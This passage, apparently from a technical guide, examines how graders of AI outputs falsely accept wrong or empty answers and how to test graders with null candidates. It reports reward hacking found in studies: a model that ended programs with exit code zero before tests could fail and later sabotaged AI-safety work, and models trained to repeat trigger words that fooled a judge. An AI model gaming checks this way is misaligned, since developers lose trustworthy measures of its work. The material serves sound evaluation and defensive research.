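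Specifications that models write on their own usually constrain the code, but often not enough. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a specification for each task from the bug report and the code. Depending on the verification tool, auditors found incorrect code that passed verification for only 3% to 6% of the specifications. But 37% to 52% left out part of the required behaviour, for instance by describing one function when the repair involved several. Such a specification can reject the original bug and still accept an incomplete repair.

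They also measured how much ordinary tests miss. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the benchmark's hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks. Auditors then looked for inputs on which its patches behaved differently from the official ones, and the share of tasks with a passing patch and no such difference was only 58.2%. Ma and colleagues describe the drop as about a quarter of the passing patches, but 26.8 points out of 85.0 is nearly a third. Some of those patches may be acceptable, because a bug report doesn't always specify what should happen on every input.

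### Watching a new test fail

Many programmers guard against tests that pass without working code by following a practice from test-driven development. They write each test before the code it tests and run it immediately, expecting it to fail because the code doesn't exist yet. Then they write the code and check that the test passes.

The missing code is a null candidate, so the first run checks whether the test can reject one. If `add` in the example above had started as an empty function, the test that adds 6 would have passed immediately, and the programmer would have seen that it was too weak. A first run without the code would also have exposed the Commons IO test that compared two empty outputs. SWE-bench applies the rule to its own tasks by requiring some tests to fail before the repair.

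The programmer should also read the error message, because a test can fail for the wrong reason. If the test misspells the function's name, it will fail whatever the function does. A better first run calls a correctly named function that does nothing, so the test fails only if it checks the result.

The habit of watching a new test fail checks the test only on the day it is written. If someone later changes the test data so that the expected result is empty, the test may start to accept an empty function, with no failure to alert anyone. Engineers can repeat the check at any time by emptying the function and rerunning the tests.

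## How much does a pass tell you, and what changes when outputs are selected for passing?

A pass is good evidence of correctness only if wrong outputs seldom pass. A test that passes both working code and an empty function can't help anyone tell them apart. Most graders fall between that test and a perfect one, and a short calculation shows how strong the evidence from a pass is.

### The value of one pass

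The calculation needs three numbers:

- p, the share of a model's outputs that are correct, before any grading
- t, the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts
- f, the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, which is the false-acceptance rate

The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f:

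odds after a pass = p/(1 − p) × t/f

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are correct, and the grader accepts 95% of the correct ones. The value of a pass then depends on f:

| f | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Chance that an accepted output is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 285 | 35 | 89% |
| 0.40 | 285 | 280 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 285 | 665 | 30% |

In the last row, t/f is 1, so a pass leaves the chance unchanged at 30%. A pass from a grader that accepts everything doesn't change the chance either. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), which compares graders of different strengths, uses such a grader as its weakest condition and treats it as no filtering.

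Small changes in f matter more than small changes in t. Raising t from 0.95 to 1 increases t/f from 19 to 20, while cutting f from 0.05 to 0.025 increases t/f from 19 to 38.

Even when f is low, a noticeable share of passes can be wrong if few outputs are correct. Harbor-Index's graders accepted only 0.7% of the failed agent runs, but 173 of the 1,414 runs had completed the task. Of the 143 runs they accepted, 9 (about 6%) had failed the task.

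### How often the model produces nulls

The rate f is an average over the wrong outputs that a particular model produces. Suppose a share n of them are empty, and the grader accepts empty outputs at a rate f₀ and other wrong outputs at a rate f₁. Then

f = n f₀ + (1 − n) f₁

Here is the effect on a grader that accepts every empty output and 5% of other wrong outputs, again with 30% of all outputs correct:

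| Share of wrong outputs that are empty | f | Chance that an accepted output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 89% |
| 1% | 0.06 | 87% |
| 20% | 0.24 | 63% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 44% |

Accepting empty outputs therefore does little harm if the model almost never produces them. Someone who can see that a particular output isn't empty can also use f₁ instead of f for that output, but in an automated system often nobody checks the outputs.

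The same grader can have very different false-acceptance rates for different models, even when no outputs are empty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured this on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, using a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Presumably the stronger model's mistakes are subtler.

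When a grader gives a numerical score, developers can partly correct for this. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models (models trained to score answers). With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. When Iyengar set the passing score separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the number fell to 9. A test suite that only passes or fails outputs has no passing score to adjust, so a developer who switches to a new model has to measure f again.

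### Why ten checks can be worth no more than one

Suppose a grader accepts an output only if it passes ten checks, and the checks are independent, meaning that a wrong output's result on one doesn't affect its chances on the others. If each check passes half of all wrong outputs, only (1/2)¹⁰ of them, or 1 in 1,024, pass all ten.

Now suppose each of the ten checks loops over the items in the output. An empty output has no items, so it passes all ten. If 20% of the wrong outputs are empty and the checks are independent for the rest, f is 0.2 + 0.8/1,024, or just over 20%. Adding 90 more checks of the same kind would not bring f below 20%.

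Most sets of checks are somewhere between these extremes. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) borrows a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent checks a set is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of checks and ρ is the average correlation between them. Ten checks with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent checks, and adding more with the same correlation can't raise that above 2. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading LLM judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. But if only one output in a hundred is empty, the checks can have an average correlation near zero and still all pass every empty output.

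Asking a judge again has the same weakness. Iyengar examined eight LLM judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and a third of those answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. Iyengar then compared a single call with a majority vote over nine, sending each call to a judge picked at random. Nine calls raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio t/f fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. The extra calls did help on GPQA's science questions, where they cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%.

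Adding tests may not help much either. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found only a weak relationship between the size of a test suite written by a language model and the share of real bugs it detected.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A pass gives certainty only if f, the chance that a wrong output passes, is exactly 0. For most programs, no finite set of test inputs makes f 0, because some wrong program will give the right output on all of them.

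Passes can still make correctness much more likely. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false, and she calls such a test severe. Ten independent checks are a severe test if a wrong output has an even chance of passing each one, because it will then fail at least one of them 1,023 times out of 1,024. Ten checks that only loop over an output's items all pass when there are no items, so they don't test whether the output is empty, although they may severely test the items in a non-empty output.

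Someone deciding whether to trust a pass needs the prior odds that an output is correct, which Mayo's account doesn't use. If only 2% of a model's outputs are correct, most of the outputs that pass are wrong, even when the grader rejects 95% of wrong outputs.

### Sampling until a candidate passes

A model that is right only 2% of the time can still look useful if a program samples from it until something passes. On each try, one of three things happens:

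1. The candidate is correct and the grader accepts it, with probability pt.
2. The candidate is wrong and the grader accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
3. The grader rejects the candidate, and the program tries again.

A rejected candidate has no effect on the next try. So whenever the program stops, the chance that it has kept a correct candidate is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Sampling more outputs makes a pass more likely to turn up, but it doesn't change the probability that a passing output is correct, because the formula doesn't include the number of tries. With p = 0.02, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, that probability is 0.019/(0.019 + 0.049), or about 28%, whether the model gets one try or many.

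If the program gives up after N tries, Iyengar's formula multiplies this 28% ceiling by the chance that anything has passed, which is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the 6.8% chance that a single candidate passes. With the same numbers:

| Tries allowed | At least one candidate is correct | Program keeps a correct one | Program keeps a wrong one | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 93% |
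| 10 | 18% | 14% | 36% | 49% |
| 50 | 64% | 27% | 70% | 3% |
| 100 | 87% | 28% | 72% | 0% |

With 100 tries, the model almost certainly produces something that passes, and it probably produces a correct candidate too. But the program usually keeps a wrong one, because the grader can't distinguish it from a correct one.

Sampling also makes rare empty outputs matter more. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are empty, and the grader accepts them all but rejects every other wrong output. Empty outputs then make up about 2% of what the program keeps if the model is right half the time, but about a third if it is right 2% of the time.

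### The ceiling on real tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task, and 50 per MBPP task, from models of varying ability. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the grader, and the larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine which accepted programs were correct.

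The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. For some models, an accepted program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could have let them match GPT-4o. The effect came mostly from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accept a larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of Vicuna-7B's, and presents this as a replication. The finding can hold alongside Stroebl and colleagues' result, which it may seem to contradict, because Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. The second share also depends on how many wrong programs a model writes, and GPT-4o writes far fewer. Suppose that Vicuna-7B is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 87%, and that the tests accept every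 correct program. With Iyengar's values of f, about 12% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs are wrong, against 4% of GPT-4o's.

The ceiling formula applies to one task at a time. Across a whole benchmark, Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong passes grew with the number of tries. The models solved the easy tasks in the first few tries, so later passes came mostly from hard tasks, where wrong passes are more common. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the tasks and a 2% chance on the rest, with t and f as before. The share of accepted candidates that are wrong rises from 6% after one try per task to 36% with unlimited tries.

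Whether to keep sampling depends on how harmful a wrong pass is. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to accepting a correct program, a penalty of up to 8 to accepting a wrong one, and 0 to accepting none. If the penalty is C, accepting a pass is worthwhile on average only when its chance of being correct is above C/(1 + C), which is 80% for a penalty of 4. At that penalty, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they report, even though they set the cost of computing to zero. In some cases the best number was zero. At lower penalties the best number varied a lot, and it was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models.

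Sampling a few candidates with a good grader is fairly safe. Iyengar proves that false acceptances reduce the chance of success by at most N × f, compared with an otherwise identical grader that accepts no wrong candidates. With ten tries and f = 0.001, the loss is at most one percentage point.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested selection from only three candidates in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* If a task had a reference solution, they used the task only if its grader accepted that solution and rejected a blank or do-nothing submission. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming tasks, giving 500 sets of candidates. Keeping the program from each set that passed the most public examples produced 453 correct submissions, while asking the same model to choose produced 376.

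The difference between 453 and 376 exaggerates how badly the models judged, because most of it came from cases where a model returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions, which raised the total to 437 and left the two methods 16 submissions apart.

A stricter grader can raise the ceiling even if it rejects most correct candidates. With p = 0.02, a grader that accepts 10% of correct candidates and 0.1% of wrong ones has a ceiling of 67% instead of 28%, but the program would need about 336 tries on average to get a pass, instead of 15. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) credits Dorner and colleagues with working out this trade-off between accuracy and computation. According to Gupta and Joshi, Dorner and colleagues' theory also implies that results from a few samples can't predict the ceiling, which depends on how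 the grader behaves at its strictest.

A strict grader can reduce the number of solved tasks when there is only one attempt at each. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt through an LLM judge lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%. The judge rejected some correct changes, and there was no second attempt to replace them.

### When an empty output earns more than an attempt

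Reinforcement learning also selects outputs for passing, and it changes the model so that it produces more of them. Suppose the grader gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An empty output then earns f₀ on average, the rate at which the grader accepts empty outputs. An attempt earns pt + (1 − p)f. An empty output therefore earns more if

f₀ > pt + (1 − p)f

With t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the average reward for an attempt rises with the model's accuracy:

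| Chance that an attempt is correct | Average reward for an attempt |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.77 |

If the model is right 20% of the time, a grader that accepts more than 23% of empty outputs gives them a higher average reward than real attempts. Several of the LLM judges described earlier accepted empty outputs more often than that. The risk is greatest on hard tasks and early in training, when attempts score lowest. A penalty for long answers adds to the risk. If it lowers the average reward for an attempt by 0.1, the threshold falls from 23% to 13%.

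When training compares an answer with its group, the answer's advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. Gupta and Joshi give the formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question, one blank and seven attempts, and the grader accepts the blank answer and two of the attempts. The average reward is 3/8, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.29 and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.77. Training therefore encourages the blank answer as much as each accepted attempt. The seven attempts have an average advantage of −0.18, so on balance training discourages attempting an answer.

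If this continues until all eight answers are blank and the grader accepts them all, every advantage is zero and there is no training signal. There is still no signal if the grader is inconsistent and accepts only some of the blanks. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and here they all apply to the same blank answer, so their effects on its probability cancel.

Repairing the grader at this point may not fix the model. Eight rejected blanks all get the same reward, so their advantages are still zero. The model can recover if it still makes an occasional attempt, or if training includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Otherwise the developer has to go back to an earlier version.

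### Training runs that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues began testing judges with empty-sounding answers after a training run collapsed in this way. With Qwen2.5 72B as the judge, the model being trained drifted far from its starting point, and its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". In Zhao and colleagues' later tests, this judge accepted that phrase more than 60% of the time, so genuine attempts to answer would have had to pass about as often to earn as much reward.

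Training with a faulty judge doesn't always collapse onto empty outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu that repeated the same training on MATH problems with ten random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, within about 170 training steps, and the other five didn't. This suggests that chance events early in training can decide the outcome.

A program can similarly earn reward by stopping early. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025) describes a model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to end the program with exit code zero before any test could fail. The grader counted this as a pass. The same trick works on every task whose grader treats exit code zero as a pass.

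Anthropic had given the model information about such tricks, so the case doesn't show how readily a model would find them unaided. The consequences extended to unrelated tests, where the model also behaved worse, for instance by sabotaging work on AI safety.

### Random errors and errors a model can repeat

Some grading errors don't lead to a collapse. Suppose a grader makes mistakes at random, regardless of what the output looks like. A wrong output earns f on average and a correct one earns t. Subtracting the group average removes the reward they have in common, so the strength of the training signal depends on t − f.

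*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by training a small model on about 10,000 Python problems and adding random errors to the rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model still learned when t − f was positive, but more slowly or to a lower final level. It learned nothing when t − f was zero, and collapsed when it was negative. A strict grader can therefore be good for sampling but poor for training. The grader that accepts 10% of correct candidates and 0.1% of wrong ones has a t/f of 100, but a t − f of only about 0.1.

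Models can often tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although t − f was still 0.4.

A developer who knows the error rates can also correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) added 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, then replaced each reward r with

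(r − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2)

A pass becomes worth 1.29 and a failure −0.14. On average, a wrong output now earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, which is zero, and a correct one earns 1. Models trained with this correction ended up close to models trained with correct rewards. But the correction wouldn't prevent a collapse onto empty outputs if the grader always accepts them, because the model would get 1.29 every time.

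Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that a model can learn to repeat. They trained small models on arithmetic with a grader that was correct except that it accepted any answer containing a chosen trigger word or phrase. One of their Qwen models reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct grader and 64.3% when the trigger was "Certainly". When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write code it couldn't run and then give an arbitrary number.

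The same word did much less harm when the grader accepted it less reliably:

- At 100%, training collapsed.
- At 80%, the Qwen model started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps, although it had not caught up by the end.
- At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word, and training was only slightly slower than normal.

The condition for empty outputs helps to explain this if we account for learning. The models began with about 20% of answers correct, so at first even a word that worked only 50% of the time earned more than an attempt. But they could learn to get about 90% right, and attempts would then earn more than a word that worked 80% of the time, though never more than one that always worked. The outcome seems to depend on whether the model learns to answer correctly faster than it learns to use the word, so comparing the two rewards at the start of training doesn't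 predict it.

How often the model already produces the trigger also matters. Egashira and colleagues tried many three-word phrases on another model, OLMo3-7B. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" both tended to appear in worse-than-average answers. Before training, "reason step by" appeared in 13% of answers. Rewarding it led the model to repeat the prompt, which contains those words, instead of answering, and accuracy ended at 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in 6% of answers before training and then disappeared, and accuracy reached 89%. A developer should therefore count how often the model returns empty answers before training it. The rate can be high. For example, 12% of Qwen3 14B's GPQA answers were empty.

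Some false acceptances seem hard for a model to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that weak tests on MBPP raised the reward during training without changing accuracy on other problems, and that false acceptances didn't become more common over 800 steps. To pass those tests with wrong programs, a model has to make a different mistake on each task, whereas it can give the same empty answer every time. In their review, 44 of the 46 training studies used a Qwen model, so nearly all of this evidence comes from one family of models.

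Using a correct grader some of the time can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, the models whose accuracy had levelled off too low with the trigger "Certainly" came close to normal. With "python", they had to use the correct grader on every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside their correct answers.

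Li, Wu and Liu instead trained their judge to reject the answers that had fooled it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this training prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets and cut the average number of false acceptances per run from 655 to 42. A new search still found short texts that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

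## How do you test a grader with trivial outputs before relying on it?

The test needs a few candidates for each task, a written list of the verdicts they should get, and the program that will score real outputs. The procedure is:

1. For each task, write down which verdict each test candidate should get, and why.
2. Run null and trivial candidates on every task, through the same programs that will process real outputs.
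3. Run a reference solution on every task, and a correct alternative wherever a task has more than one right answer.
4. Record the verdict for each task and candidate, not just the total score.
5. Investigate every verdict that differs from the written one. An unexpected pass means that the grader is defective, the task is faulty, or the candidate was acceptable after all.
6. Repair the grader or the task and run everything again.
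7. Keep the candidates as regression tests, which catch old faults that come back, and rerun them after every change to the grader, its prompt or the judging model.

The null candidates take little compute to run when the grader is ordinary code, because a do-nothing agent never calls a model. Reference solutions take the most work, but many benchmarks already have them.

### Writing the expected verdicts

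Testers need to decide the expected verdicts before running the grader, because someone who has just seen it accept an empty file can usually think of a reason why that was fine.

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that follows this rule. It has 1,301 tasks in which an agent designs parts, circuits or buildings with professional engineering software, and a program written for each task checks the agent's files. Before running that program, the task writers labelled alternative and defective candidates based on the task's requirements. A second person then reviewed the labels without relying on the program's verdicts. After a disagreement, the team reviewed the task's specification and ran the checks again.

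| Candidate | Number tested | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 96 | 96 |
| Correct alternative | 85 | 85 |
| Empty delivery | 21 | 0 |
| Report of the results without the design files | 21 | 0 |

The last row is a useful trivial output to test on any task that requires the agent to produce a file. In it, the agent reports the measurements of a design it never made.

These results are good but narrow. The programs accepted all 96 reference solutions only after the team had reviewed and repaired them. The empty deliveries all came from one type of task, in which the agent chooses its own software. Since every task has its own checking program, 21 rejections are weak evidence about the other 1,280 or so. Running an empty delivery through all of them would show whether they reject it too, and would require no model calls.

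Besides an empty delivery, the unchanged starting file is a null candidate when the task is to improve an existing design, since an agent can hand back the file it received. On one of EngiWorld's surface-modelling tasks, that file scores 0.880 out of 1. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.804, worse than if it had changed nothing, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.892. A tester who tried only empty deliveries would see a score of zero and miss this baseline.

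Gao and colleagues publish the starting score and warn that a positive score on such a task doesn't always mean an improvement. Some of their other tasks avoid the problem with a different formula:

score = (m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

Here m is the quality of the agent's design, m₀ that of the starting design and m₁ that of an improved reference design. The program sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. An unchanged file has m = m₀, so it scores 0.

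The tester should list every way to submit no work on a task, such as an empty reply, missing files or the original files returned unchanged, and add at least one constant answer to the list. Mutation testing can supply harder candidates later.

### Running the whole pipeline

One program collects the agent's reply or files, another parses them, the grader gives a verdict, and a last program turns the verdicts into a score. A fault at any of these steps can make an empty output pass. Calling the comparison function by hand would probably not have exposed the reported flaw in FieldWorkArena, because its comparison method looks sound in principle. Wang and colleagues also tell designers to ensure that every category of task goes through the full scoring process, so that none gets points without a check of the content.

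Some details matter when running the candidates:

- Each run should start from a fresh copy of the task. Otherwise, files left by the reference solution could let the do-nothing agent pass.
- A crash should count as an error, not as a failure. A grader that crashes on an empty file hasn't rejected it.
- The tester should also predict the total score and the number of tasks behind it. If the scoring program silently drops tasks that crash, a reference solution can score 100% on a benchmark that is missing half its tasks.

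A broken environment rejects every candidate, so rejecting trivial outputs is evidence that a grader works only if it also accepts the reference solution. *Veritas* gives an example from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where each task comes with a script that solves it, called the oracle. In the researchers' set-up, the oracle failed on 22 of 66 tasks and got no verdict on 10 more, and the environment for one other task could not be built. The researchers attributed these problems to their set-up, not the benchmark, and excluded all 33 tasks.

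The graders rejected every no-op (a run that does nothing) on the remaining 33 tasks and on 39 tasks from a related science benchmark. Without the oracle runs, someone could have reported that the graders rejected a no-op on all 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, even though no run could have passed on half of them.

Running the grader on correct solutions also finds false rejections. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) describes a system that turns a programmer's session with a coding agent into a written specification. To test the specification, a second agent writes the code again from it, and several graders judge the result. One grader runs test commands from the original session. Another, a language-model agent, checks whether the code meets a list of conditions.

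Before using these two graders, the researchers ran them on the original code, which had passed the company's own tests. On 9 of 81 tasks, at least one grader rejected it. In four cases, the test commands needed software that the test machine lacked. In three, the system had failed to extract a usable test. In the other two, the original change had deleted the only test file, and the grader counted the empty result as a failure. That is usually the safe choice, but here it made the grader reject correct code. The researchers dropped all nine tasks.

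### An example with five tasks

Suppose a benchmark tests whether agents can do office work for a small shop. The agent gets a customer database and a folder of invoices. Four of the five tasks have programmed graders, and an LLM judge grades the last one. The test program looks like this:

```python
results = []
for task in tasks:
    for name, expected in task.expected.items():  # written beforehand
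        for _ in range(task.repeats):             # 1 for code, 30 for the judge
            run = fresh_copy(task)
            apply_candidate(run, name)
            verdict = pipeline(run)               # "pass", "fail" or "error"
            results.append((task.id, name, expected, verdict))

unexpected = [r for r in results if r[2] != r[3]]
```

The tester expects the reference solution and the correct alternative to pass every task. The do-nothing agent should fail every task, and so should a constant candidate that writes "Done." wherever a task asks for text and changes nothing else. Unexpected verdicts are in bold:

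| Task | Reference solution | Correct alternative | Do-nothing agent | "Done." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the total of March's invoices to a file | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Change a customer's address | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Remove duplicate customer records | pass | pass | **pass** | **pass** |
| List the overdue invoices in a file | pass | **fail** | fail | fail |
| Email a customer to explain a refund | pass (30 of 30) | pass (30 of 30) | fail (30 of 30) | fail (30 of 30) |

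The do-nothing agent scores 20% instead of the expected 0%. The total alone would not show which task is responsible, but the table does.

To diagnose the unexpected pass, the tester first confirms that the candidate really did nothing, by comparing the database before and after the run. The two are identical. The next step is to decide, without looking at the grader, whether an unchanged database is a correct result. The tester opens it and finds Rosa Ortiz listed twice, once with the address rosa@example.com and once with Rosa@example.com. The instructions clearly ask the agent to remove one of these records, so the task is sound and the pass is wrong. That leaves the grader:

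```python
emails = [c.email for c in customers]
passed = len(emails) == len(set(emails))
```

The grader passes any database in which no two email addresses are the same string. Rosa's two addresses differ only in the capitalization of one letter, so the original database passed without any changes.

If no customer had appeared twice, the task itself would have been faulty, because the agent would have had nothing to remove. But if the instructions had said "remove any duplicates" and the designer had deliberately included none, leaving the database alone would have been correct, and the tester would change the expected verdict to a pass and record the reason. The dispute over impossible tasks still applies if the designer keeps such a task.

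Converting the addresses to lower case before comparing them makes the do-nothing agent fail, but an agent that deletes every customer passes, because an empty list contains no repeats. A better grader checks that one of Rosa's records remains and that every other customer is untouched. The tester adds the emptied database to the candidates for this task and runs the new grader on all of them. This also reveals whether the grader accepts only one particular record, because it would then fail the correct alternative that keeps the other one.

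In the invoice task, the grader rejected the alternative output because its invoices, though correct, are in a different order from the reference file. The instructions don't mention order, so the designer can either make the grader ignore it or tell the agent which order to use.

### Interpreting unexpected passes

Wang and colleagues set a stricter rule for null candidates in item L3 of their Agent-Eval Checklist. They tell designers to run an agent that gives empty responses on every task, and they count any task that scores above zero as flawed. This threshold is useful because it catches partial credit that a list of passes and failures would miss. But it also flags tasks on which doing nothing is correct, so a score above zero is better treated as a reason to investigate a task than as proof that the task is flawed.

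*Veritas* reports no-op results for 146 airline and banking tasks from a version of τ²-bench that includes the banking tasks released in March 2026. On 24 tasks, all of them airline tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged. Only one of the 24 also requires particular information in the agent's messages, so a no-op gets full marks on the other 23. The original τ-bench had about 19 such airline tasks, which suggests that Sierra's corrections didn't address this problem.

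An unexpected pass can also mean that the tester mislabelled the candidate. For Terminal-Bench, the same researchers made 133 candidates by damaging the oracle's work, for instance by cutting its script short or changing a number in an output file. The graders accepted 44 of them. A manual review found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement of the task, in some cases because the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. The other 10 broke a requirement that the tests didn't check. Counting all 44 as false acceptances would have overstated the number of defects more than fourfold.

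Null candidates are easier to label than damaged ones, because the tester only has to decide whether doing nothing is acceptable.

Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking at unusual results in trial runs with real agents. If agents fail tasks that should be easy, those tasks may be impossible. If they succeed only on the hard ones, there may be a shortcut that the tester's candidates didn't use.

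### Running the tests on unchanged code

For programming tasks, the natural null output is the unmodified code the agent received. This code fails SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests as long as they behave consistently, because those tests must fail before the official fix is applied.

*Veritas*, which also reports the no-op runs on Terminal-Bench, tested the graders for 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running every candidate solution three times. The official repair passed every time. On 138 tasks, the unchanged code and a version of the repair with one line missing both failed every time. On the other two tasks, both from the algebra library SymPy, a verdict changed between runs, and the paper excludes these tasks.

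Tests that don't have to meet this condition do much worse. After choosing 72 tasks on which the original code satisfied both graders, Paltenghi and Chandra gave the same graders three kinds of bad code:

- the code before the programmer's change
- the change with about half of its edits removed
- the code from a different, unrelated task

The table gives the share of tasks on which each grader accepted the code. The number of tasks varies because some runs didn't finish.

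| Code | Tasks | List of conditions | Test commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original change | 72 | 100% | 100% |
| Half of the edits removed | 66 | 47.0% | 42.4% |
| Before the change | 69 | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| From another task | 70 | 1.4% | 51.4% |

The list of conditions never accepted the unchanged code, while the test commands accepted it on more than half of the tasks. Many commands existed before the change or only checked that the program built. They accepted unchanged code more often than half-finished code, presumably because removing half of a change often breaks the program. So the commands mostly measure whether the code still works, not whether anyone made the change.

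This affects how to read the system's scores, because unchanged code would score above zero. The test commands contribute up to 3 of the 6 points, the conditions up to 2, and a comparison with the original code the last point. Unchanged code would therefore get at least 0.58 × 3, or about 1.7 points, on average. Code written from the system's specifications scored 5.06, and code written from the programmers' own descriptions scored 4.23. Both scores are well above that minimum.

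Paltenghi and Chandra give the tests the most weight because running code is the strongest sign that the new version isn't broken. That is a reason to keep the tests, but not to count all of them as evidence that the agent did the task. A designer can first run every test on the unchanged code, then use the ones that fail to check whether the agent made the change and the ones that pass to check whether it broke anything else.

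### How many runs are enough

A deterministic grader always gives the same verdict on the same candidate, so one run per task is enough and the tester needs no statistics. But some test suites are less deterministic than they look, as the SymPy tasks show, so everything is worth running two or three times at the start.

An LLM judge needs repeated trials because its verdict on the same answer can change even with randomness set to zero. MCP-Atlas is a benchmark in which one model judges all the answers. *Veritas* reports that when this judge scored the same answers twice at that setting, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

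Suppose the judge accepts a particular empty answer with probability p each time. The chance that it rejects the answer in all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest acceptance rate that remains plausible after n rejections, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above this bound, n rejections in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

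| Trials without an acceptance | Upper bound on the rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

In the office example, the judge rejected the do-nothing agent's empty email in all 30 trials, but its true acceptance rate for that email could still be as high as nearly 10%. If it had accepted the email once in 30 trials, the rate could be as high as about 15%.

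The required bound depends on what the grader is for. In the earlier example, where the model is right 2% of the time, an attempt earned an average reward of about 0.07 in training. An empty answer must earn less than that, so the tester would need at least 43 trials without an acceptance, and several hundred would give a safer margin. For a benchmark whose agents almost never return empty answers, 30 trials may be plenty.

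The bound applies only to the trivial outputs the tester tried. A judge can treat a blank space and a comma very differently, so rejecting 300 commas is no evidence that it will reject blanks. Each trivial output needs its own trials, using the same prompt and judging model that will grade real outputs.

Thirty rejections of a trivial output on one task bound the judge's acceptance rate for that task only. If the tester picks 300 tasks at random and the judge rejects the output once on each, this bounds the average acceptance rate for tasks of that kind at about 1%, but a few of the tasks could still have a much higher rate. Thirty trials on each of ten tasks don't amount to 300 independent trials, because the judge may happen to do well on all ten tasks. Some systems also store a judge's reply and reuse it when the same request is repeated, so the tester has to switch this off to get a new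 judgment on each trial.

Trying one candidate 30 times on each task in a 500-task benchmark would take 15,000 calls to the judge. The designer can make fewer calls by first trying each candidate once on every task, which will probably expose any task where the judge usually accepts that candidate. The designer can then repeat the trials on a random sample of tasks and on any task with an unexpected verdict. If code rejects empty answers before they reach the judge, those answers need only one run per task to confirm that the rule works.

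By the same calculation, EngiWorld's 21 rejections out of 21 empty deliveries would be compatible with a false-acceptance rate of up to 13%, even if those deliveries had been a random sample of the benchmark's tasks.

### Choosing between graders

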